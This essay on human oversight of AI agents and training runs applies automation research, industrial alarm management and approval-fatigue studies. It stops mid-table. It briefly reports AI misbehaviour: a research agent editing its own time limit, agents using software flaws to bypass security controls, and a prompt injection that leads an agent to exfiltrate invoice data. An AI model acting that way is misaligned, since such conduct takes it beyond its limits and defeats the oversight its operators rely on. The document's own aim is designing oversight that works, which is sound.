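All these figures are about keeping a run going, and none measures whether the run is teaching the model to cheat. Software that restarts a healthy run within a minute will restart a harmful one just as quickly, so automation has mostly removed the easy part of the job for the people on watch.

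### Ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the work that automation leaves to people is so difficult. The paper was mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over routine control. She wrote that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators all the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

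The operators are left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Their attention fades while they monitor. An automatic alarm can replace their monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Taking over is harder than ordinary control because the automation usually fails when something unusual is happening, and by then the operators are out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. She also warned that later generations of operators will lack the skills that the first generation learned from manual control.

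Automation quickly leaves engineers with little practice. At the Llama 3 rate, six engineers sharing the duty equally would each have handled one significant intervention every 108 days. An engineer who joined after the automation was working well might never have recovered a run by hand.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when automation fails and people have to take over. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make choices. Some decided everything themselves, some received advice, and at the highest level of automation the program decided alone. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

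People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They had noticed the basic facts just as well but understood less well what those facts meant. This loss of understanding was greatest under full automation and smaller when people had kept part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris put it down to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. Nobody loses a skill in one laboratory session, so this problem is separate from the skill loss that worried Bainbridge, and even an expert in full practice can lose track of what a system is doing.

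Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation in 2014. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people worse at coping when the automation failed. This effect was greatest when machines chose the action as well as analysing the information. For a jump in training loss, monitoring software could therefore gather the charts, the recent data and the latest code changes, and let the engineer work out what to do. When a processor fails, the engineer's understanding matters much less, so full automation is better.

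### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply a stronger version of Bainbridge's argument to agents. They claim that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. That person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished and soon starts judging by quick impressions, such as how fluent the agent's plan sounds. The agent also takes over the work that kept the user's skills fresh, so the user eventually approves work they could no longer do themselves.

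Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds smooth and confident, the next model will produce more of it and be harder to check.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The best-supported step is that people lose track of an automated system while it works, which Endsley and Kiris measured directly. The evidence for lasting damage to skills is weaker. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite recorded brain activity and found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may only mean the writing took less effort, and writing an essay is very different from checking an agent's work. Other evidence comes from programmers, who report that their job has become dull and that they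 feel distant from their code.

A medical study gives better evidence that skills can fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. To show that working with agents has the same effect on overseers, someone would have to follow overseers for several months and then test them without the agents.

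The word "degrades" also covers several different losses. Tired attention recovers with rest, and an engineer who has lost track of a run can read up on it, but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. However, experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newcomers do, which suggests that people learn where agents go wrong even if they get worse at the underlying work.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that depend on one another. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points suggest that adaptation will be slower and harder, but they don't rule it out.

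They propose more than 20 remedies, several of which affect who does what. Overseers should regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Nobody who benefits from an agent's output being approved should oversee that agent. Written limits on what an agent may do alone would save people's attention for decisions that need it. Managers could also plant tests and give overseers who miss too many a break or more training.

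The remedies come mostly from other fields, and how well they work for people who oversee agents is not yet known. Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike systems that stop them relying too heavily on AI, and that timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance.

Unaided practice seems the most sensible remedy to try first. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece that makes much the same argument, compares it to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and recommends that employers require it rather than rely on good intentions. A training team could do this with little effort by having an engineer diagnose an old failure from the raw logs once a month before reading the automatic system's diagnosis.

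### Steering, watching and auditing in a laboratory

Samir Passi, who co-wrote that position paper, has also studied oversight in practice. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews and on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks acceptably. They set the tasks, ran the agents without watching them continuously, and then examined the results and logs.

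Checking an agent's steps afterwards revealed an error that could not be seen in its final numbers. The scientists had asked the agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range.

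This kind of auditing can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a separate study in which five cooperating agents answered a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take almost half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

Passi and Singh consider live watching even harder, because a person has to interpret the same amount of detail while it changes. A scientist they call Ryo got around this in a task about how flies walk by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so if they didn't, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong. But he also described an error such a plot could miss. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and still produce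 a believable chart.

An engineer watching a training run could use a few well-chosen charts in the same way. Ryo's plot is an encouraging example, but the team did not follow its agents live, so the study offers little evidence about how well people can do that for hours.

Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The scientists argued about how much to explain. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but used more computing. Detailed instructions also take people longer to write, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

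A limit works only if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh recount how the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit its experiments had exceeded, instead of making the experiments faster.

The study covers a few cases from one laboratory and doesn't measure how many errors each kind of oversight catches. Its examples fit the last row of the table, where harm is slow, the work can be repeated and only an expert can judge the method. The laboratory's choice to check the work afterwards seems right for such tasks, but it would not suit an agent with access to a live database.

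### AI agents as first responders

Software companies are debating whether an AI agent should be the first to respond when something breaks. Boris Tane, an engineer who has founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents can already do most of the on-call work. At present, an engineer gets paged, searches the logs, guesses at a cause and loses hours. As AI helps companies release software faster, these interruptions become frequent enough to limit how much they can build. Tane would have agents sort the alerts, investigate and fix what they can. The agents would page a person only when a problem is really new, and would provide the evidence they had already collected.

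AI already does some on-call work. Anthropic uses its model Claude as the first responder when the automatic system that builds and tests its code fails. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude reads every relevant alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page the on-call engineer or let the problem wait until morning. This lets engineers sleep more, but if Claude wrongly decides that a problem can wait, the mistake may go unnoticed until morning. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that agents are also helping smaller teams find the causes of failures.

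Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many problems but worries about those they can't. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise when it can't solve a problem and call a person. Hochstein thinks it may instead keep trying and make matters worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have done to the system since. They might even have to fight the agents, which would still be trying to repair the system.

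Hochstein's concern comes partly from a talk by OpenAI about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. A colleague who did that to finish a job would seem unreasonable, and Hochstein expects more capable agents to become harder to predict. Automation has already caused milder problems in training runs. Lablup's software restarted a run 30 times without success, and at ByteDance a diagnostic tool accidentally removed a speed setting and slowed the processors it was supposed to check. Neither caused lasting damage, because engineers could easily undo what the software had done.

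Published success rates are also a reason for caution. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of several agents on 86 problems in diagnosing and running cloud software. It solved 66% of them at least once in five tries, compared with the previous best of 42%. But on a live system, each failed attempt could change something and make the next one harder. On 63 problems of unfamiliar types, a small model they had trained solved 43% per attempt, and the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41%. Newer models would probably do better, but Yang and colleagues also name unsafe actions as a barrier to using such agents in companies.

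Tane's plan would also recreate Bainbridge's problem. If agents handle every ordinary incident, the engineers will see only the strangest ones and have no routine cases to practise on. The collected evidence would help them catch up if it is accurate and covers the agent's own actions.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if a company decides separately what an agent may look at and what it may change. Letting an agent read logs and propose a cause carries little risk. The agent can also take reversible steps from a written list, such as restarting a service, but after two or three failed attempts it should stop and page someone. The engineer who responds needs a complete list of the agent's changes and a switch, out of the agents' reach, that halts all further repairs.

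## Designing alarms that people can answer

Paging an engineer at night helps only if the engineer has good reason to take the page seriously. An alarm here means a signal that requires a timely response from a person. Since the 1990s, refineries, chemical plants and power stations have been working out how to separate alarms from notices that require no response, largely because of accidents in which operators had far too many alarms to answer.

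### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators shut down most of the affected units that morning but kept the catalytic cracker running. A valve there had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept filling a vessel that could not drain, overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare, and broke one of them. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Nobody died, but 26 people suffered minor injuries.

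By then the staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. In the last 11 minutes two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them. The refinery had given 87% of its 2,040 alarms high priority, so the operators could not pick out the urgent ones by their labels.

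HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also attributes the explosion to screens that gave no overview of the process, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. But the operators needed to work out that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, and the alarms left them very little time to think.

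A few years later HSE published a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, drew heavily on it for its 1999 guide, EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation followed in 2009 with an American standard, ISA-18.2. A later international standard, IEC 62682, takes much the same approach.

### Deciding what deserves an alarm

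A plant that follows these standards first writes down its rules, such as what counts as an alarm, how to rank alarms and who may change them. A team of operators, engineers and safety staff then reviews every existing or proposed alarm, a step called rationalisation in the standards.

The team first asks whether each signal should be an alarm. According to Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms*, ISA-18.2 requires an alarm to indicate a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Sands, who co-chaired the committee behind the standard, adds that the response must be defined and must be necessary "in minutes, not days". A disk that will fill in three weeks fails this test, so it belongs on a list of jobs for the morning. A broken processor that software has already replaced also fails, because no one needs to respond.

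Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* recommends checking whether another alarm already indicates the same condition. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a checklist for industrial sites, asks whether alarms prompt people to do things the plant should have automated.

For each alarm that passes, the team records why it exists, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. These answers largely determine when the alarm should go off. Suppose a training run saves checkpoints to a disk that fills by 1% every five minutes, and an engineer needs 30 minutes to wake up and free some space. The disk will fill by another 6% in that time, so the alarm must go off by the time the disk is 94% full, and preferably well before.

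The team then sets the alarm's priority based on how bad the consequence is and how little time there is to prevent it. If nobody can name a consequence or a useful response, the team should delete the alarm, even if the measurement is interesting.

Systems change, so the team has to repeat this work. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, suggests starting with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It also recommends applying proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarms to see what operators would have received. An organisation that keeps its agents' logs could easily do this and also check whether the new settings would have hidden any known incident.

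Operators should take part in the review, but a single operator's opinion is not enough. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) had 13 qualified operators work through the same simulated plant upset and rate the usefulness of its 28 alarms on a standard questionnaire. Their agreement scored 0.175 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Six operators in another scenario scored 0.196. The questionnaire may explain some of the disagreement, since "action" and "check" are hard to tell apart, but operators often rated an alarm as a nuisance when a colleague thought it required action.

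### The recommended numbers and the evidence for them

The IChemE Safety Centre collects the main targets from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, the matching IEC standard, and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. That edition of ISA-18.2 is no longer current, and a new edition of EEMUA 191 came out in 2024.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
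| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | More than 5% |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Far from this |

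A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The target of one alarm in ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nobody derived it from an experiment. David Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, contends in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* that ISA-18.2 essentially reused earlier numbers. Atkinson shows how another target, a score for how useful operators find their alarms, came to be stated with more confidence over time. EEMUA's 1999 guide warned that the value came from industrial experience and had no basis in theory, but the 2013 edition kept the value without the warning.

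Many plants exceed the target for average alarm rate. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, which Strobhar co-wrote, cites a survey of 37 consoles that found a mean of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and a median of 1.77. It also describes two experiments at Louisiana State University that tested how many alarms people could manage.

In one experiment, students who had learned to run a pipeline simulator answered alarms for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, and significantly more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) reports the same pattern and recommends no more than one alarm a minute. In the other experiment, professional operators worked for an hour at a time at 15 to 30 alarms in ten minutes. They spent 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost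 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, ten minutes of alarms took about 13 minutes to handle, so a queue built up, mostly of low-priority alarms.

The simulated alarms took seconds to answer and the operators had nothing else to do, which may be why these results make the official target look ten times too strict. Chemical Engineering's *understand cure high alarm rates* accepts that people can handle ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if each one needs a response as simple as starting a spare pump. An engineer who has to read an agent's log before deciding anything will need much closer to the ten minutes per alarm that the official target assumes. The targets are also meant for someone awake at a console, and an alarm every ten minutes would be intolerable for an on-call engineer trying to sleep.

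### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have the best records of how many alarms people face when nobody limits the number. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes at each bed.

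Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds and found that 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms judged. This patient's heartbeat was faint in six of the seven available electrical signals, and the monitor missed beats that were clear in the seventh. The 88.8% is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a typical patient, but this case shows how one badly matched monitor can overwhelm a unit with false alarms.

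Another patient had an irregular heartbeat of about 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced alarms for both the fast rate and the irregular rhythm, averaging 211 an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the rhythm alarm to silent.

Many of the true alarms needed no response either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those of a patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 of the 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment.

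Staff who hear alarms all day can stop responding to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported 2010 case in which a patient died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Researchers still do not know how closely fatigue follows the number of alarms, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that they do not agree on how to measure fatigue.

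Reducing the number of alarms is easier than proving that patients benefit. In a before-and-after comparison on a single cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues changed the default heart alarms and cut the audible ones by 89%, from nearly 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviews nine studies of attempts to manage alarms better in intensive care. The attempts mostly reduced alarms and fatigue, but few studies measured patient outcomes. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) could not establish whether the improvements last or whether combining several measures works better than using one.

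### How false alarms change what people do

In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms. They told the students what share of the alarms would be real. About nine in ten students answered roughly that share, for example about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. Psychologists call this probability matching. It is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike, because a person who answers a random quarter of them misses three quarters of the real ones.

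A person complies with an alarm system by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by doing other work while it is silent. People rely on a system less when it misses problems. False alarms make them comply less, and in 2007 Stephen Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms also damaged reliance and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed on whether needless alarms make people respond more slowly. In 2015 Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly the more needless alarms they had received in the previous two hours. A patient who needed a lot of care could have caused both the alarms and the delay. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied alerts that warn air traffic controllers when aircraft are getting too close to each other. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet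 controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore them more often or respond more slowly. The controllers could see the aircraft for themselves and had often acted before the alert. An alarm about an agent should therefore arrive with the commands that triggered it, so that the engineer can judge it without trusting the monitor.

In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton also found that the share of important alarms mattered less than expected. People detected them equally well whether they made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, but detection did depend on how fast alarms arrived. However, the experiment tested whether people could find important alarms in a stream, which is different from deciding whether to get out of bed for one.

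Wickens and Dixon claimed in a 2007 paper that an automatic aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. They pooled 20 studies and fitted a line to the results, which showed the benefit of an aid falling to zero at that point. Below it, people did worse because they kept following bad advice, especially when they were busy.

The figure is an average across very different tasks, not a natural limit. In principle, a careful person can get some useful information from any aid that does better than chance, and can ignore one that doesn't. "Right 70% of the time" also means little when problems are rare. If 10 agent sessions in 10,000 need action, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but misses all 10.

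### Why most alarms about rare problems are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions during an eight-hour night, and 10 of them need someone to step in. Its monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. An alarm arrives every 4.4 minutes on average, and only about 8% of them are real.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

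where p is the base rate (the share of sessions that need action), H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, almost every session is harmless, and even a small F produces more alarms than all the real problems put together.

An average of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes is poor by the process industry's standards. At ten minutes each, checking one night's 109 alarms would take 18 hours. An engineer who matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, as Bliss's students did, would answer about nine of the 109, and on average fewer than one of those nine would be real.

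The table shows what different improvements would do.

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | One alarm every | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 100 | 8% | 4.4 min | 1 |
| Catches every problem, still flags 1% of harmless sessions | 10 | 100 | 9% | 4.4 min | 0 |
| Better monitor that catches 90% and flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 25 min | 1 |
| Original monitor with a stricter threshold | 7 | 10 | 41% | 28 min | 3 |
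| Original plus a second check that removes 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 27 min | 1.9 |
| Original plus a second check that removes only half the false alarms and 10% of real ones | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 8.3 min | 1.9 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would reduce the engineer's workload far more than catching the tenth problem would change it. At ten minutes each, the remaining 19 alarms would take just over three hours to check. But the company can't get this improvement just by setting a stricter threshold for alarms. If the scores for harmful and harmless sessions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions would catch only about 70% of harmful ones.

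A second automatic check works well if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second copy of the same model reading the same log will probably flag the same harmless command. A program that looks up whether the agent had permission to use a file adds new information. Any check that can cancel false alarms can also cancel real ones, so the company should keep the cancelled alarms and have someone review a sample.

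Even if only 8% of alarms are real, or about one in twelve, that may be good enough for serious problems. Checking every alarm is worthwhile whenever missing a problem costs more than about 12 times as much as checking an alarm. But it is hard for people to keep checking carefully after eleven false alarms in a row.

Operators will also make mistakes with real alarms. HSE notes that safety calculations typically assume an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system, and at best one time in a hundred. Atkinson complains that analysts often use the one-in-ten figure without real justification. If it were correct here, the company would deal properly with about eight of its ten problems.

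### Removing alarms without hiding a fault

If alarms were independent, more than ten of the night's 109 would fall in the same ten minutes only about once in 800 nights. A flood therefore almost always has a common cause, such as an update that breaks a tool hundreds of agents are using. Plants have several ways to prevent floods and needless repeats, but each can also hide a real fault.

A delay holds an alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time. In San Francisco, a 30-second delay would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but the alarms for the 12 emergencies would each have sounded half a minute later. A delay can also miss a fault that keeps coming and going, because no single episode lasts long enough.

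A deadband stops an alarm from switching on and off when a measurement hovers around its limit. For example, a disk alarm might come on at 90% full and clear only when usage falls below 85%. If usage drops to 86% and then climbs to 99%, the engineer gets no new alert, because the original alarm never cleared. A separate alarm at 97% would alert the engineer to the second rise.

Grouping combines alarms that share a cause into one. Honeywell's *SYNOPSIS* reports that engineers at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B found they could reduce 696 alarms from duplicated protection equipment to 233. The operators were used to frequent alarms and resisted having fewer. Grouping can hide an unrelated fault that happens at the same time. If 200 agents lose access to a database and one of them responds by trying another team's password, that agent's alarm must be shown separately.

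Suppression by operating state silences alarms that are meaningless in the current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is off. Without it, people may turn off every alarm. Drillers had turned off their rig's alarm system before a blowout killed five workers at an Oklahoma gas well in January 2018. According to the engineering consultancy exida, the US Chemical Safety Board named the lack of alarms suited to the rig's operating state as one of several contributing factors.

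Suppressing alarms based on a system's state is risky because the recorded state may be wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. A company might suppress alarms about internet connections during hacking tests because it believes the test environment has no internet access. In the incidents at Anthropic described earlier, the environment did have access, so that rule would have silenced the alarm staff most needed.

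Shelving lets an operator silence a troublesome alarm for a limited time. It is the easiest of these methods to misuse, because the alarm disappears from the list and the next shift may not know about it. Every shelved alarm should therefore have an owner and an expiry time, and operators should not be able to shelve the most serious alarms.

Removing alarms can also remove information that people use, which Stanton argues is why schemes to reduce alarms have worked less well than expected. The simplest answer is to stop the sound and keep the record. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarine crews who check security alerts that an AI system has analysed. Some of these alerts come from how the manufacturer set up the system and never clear. The proposed software would hide more low-value alerts when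 the crew is busy, keep everything it hides for later audit, and regularly require someone to review a sample. They have not yet tested the design on a crew.

### Two alarms worked through

The table applies these steps to a training run whose loss is slowly rising and an agent that uses a password nobody gave it. The settings are invented, and a real team would adjust them based on its own records.

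| | Training loss is rising slowly | An agent uses an unauthorised password |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Average loss is more than 3% above its lowest level in the past six hours | The password is not on the list for the agent's task |
| Likely causes | Bad data, a faulty processor, a recent change of settings | A password left in a file, unclear instructions, an agent working around a block, an outdated list |
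| If nobody responds | The run wastes up to $20,000 an hour (10,000 processors at $2) | The agent may copy private data or gain more access |
| Automatic action | Save a checkpoint and collect the charts and recent changes | Block the password and pause the agent |
| Engineer's response | Check the hardware, data and changes, then continue, go back to a checkpoint or pause | Check what the agent opened or sent, replace the password and look for other agents doing the same |
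| Time to respond | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Priority | Medium | High |
| Delay and deadband | Sounds after 20 minutes, clears below 1% | None |
| Grouping | With hardware alarms from the same run | By password, but sounds again for each new system reached |
| Suppression | For 30 minutes after a planned restart | Never, including during tests |
| Shelving | Up to 2 hours, with a name and a reason | Not allowed |

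The training alarm would catch the slow overnight rise that someone would otherwise have to watch the charts to notice. Its 20-minute delay costs at most about $7,000, which is probably worth it to avoid waking an engineer for a brief wobble. Its main weakness is that it is suppressed after a planned restart. Lablup's software once restarted a run 30 times in a row, and if each restart had counted as planned, this alarm could have stayed silent throughout. Only a person should be able to mark a restart as planned, and a separate alarm should sound after the third automatic restart in an hour.

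The agent alarm has to go off immediately, because copying a file takes seconds. Its main weakness is likely to be false alarms caused by an outdated list of permissions. If a new project sets off 40 of them in one evening, the engineer should be able to correct the list for that project without turning off the alarm for everyone else.

Before switching on the training alarm, the team can run it against the charts from past runs and count how often it would have woken someone for nothing. Unauthorised password use is too rare for a test on past records to prove much, so the team should also plant a fake password where a test agent will find it and measure how long it takes before someone has checked what the agent did.

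## Asking a person to approve an agent's actions

Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts can prevent harm altogether, but only if the person reads each request carefully. Agents make many requests, nearly all of them harmless. After seeing so many harmless requests, a person can fall into the habit of approving them without examining them, which is called approval fatigue.

### How a request reaches a person

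Before a coding agent such as Claude Code runs a command, ordinary software checks the command against a list of rules. Some rules allow an action and others forbid it. If no rule applies, the software pauses the agent and shows the command to the user, who can allow it once, allow all similar commands in future, or refuse. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's manual settings require permission to edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or read files outside the folder where the agent started.

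Approval requests multiply because one instruction leads to many actions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers typed 229,000 prompts, and the agents took about 2 million actions (about 111 per session). About 46% of the actions were shell commands and 16% were changes to files. A developer who had to approve every shell command and file change would answer around 70 requests in an average session. In almost half of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed work to other agents, whose actions may need approval too.

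### What a 93% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an AI model answers most of these requests in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says one reason was that users accepted 93% of requests anyway. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. If 2 of every 100 requests deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, which is more than either of Anthropic's figures. Someone who refused 2 of every 100 at random would have the same rate, because it doesn't depend on which requests are refused.

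Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people take plans more seriously, but a plan contains more to disagree with, and many users who reject one probably just want the work done differently. To measure inattention, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

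If approval fatigue is real, every harmless request uses up some of the attention that a later, dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what would follow, using this formula for a reviewer's reliability:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and r(ℓ) is the reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous request at that point. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. The slope is how much reliability drops with each request beyond C, and r_min is the minimum reliability. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 25th. Reliability then drops to 0.6 at the 45th request and reaches the minimum of 0.2 at the 65th.

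Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions. An AI model scored the risk of each one, the riskier ones went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Sending more actions to the reviewer means fewer misjudged ones run automatically, but it also tires the reviewer. For C = 25, the best result came from sending 64% of the actions, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. The formula explains most of the difference, because reliability averages about 0.65 over 80 requests (64% of 125) and only 0.48 over all 125.

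Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and did not measure any real person's fatigue. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest. Turan chose mostly difficult actions and was the only person to label them, counting 83 of the 125 as dangerous, including many that only needed a quick check. The evidence that reviewers disagree about risk comes from three AI personas, which were almost certain to disagree because one was instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules.

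However, the model's main argument gets stronger when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. By the same formula, a reviewer who saw all 1,000 would catch about two of the dangerous ones. A monitor that caught 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would send the reviewer 19 requests, few enough to read properly, and the reviewer would catch nine of the 10 dangerous actions. This only works if the monitor is more accurate than Turan's was.

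### Testing people with dangerous requests

Two months after Turan's paper, Anthropic published a test on real people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused approval, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands.

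The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is the kind of evidence Turan lacked, and it supports the idea that reviewers get worse as they handle more requests. Turan's reviewer starts out catching every dangerous command, but these testers missed about five in six near the start, which fatigue built up during the session can't explain. They may already have had a habit of clicking yes from their own work, or may not have cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs. Asking them less often might have kept their refusal rate at 17%, which would still be poor.

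Anthropic, which sells the product that did better in this comparison, did not publish the commands or say how often the testers refused harmless requests. Without that refusal rate, nobody can tell whether the testers were unable to recognise danger or just reluctant to say no.

People have done much better in two smaller studies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

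Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
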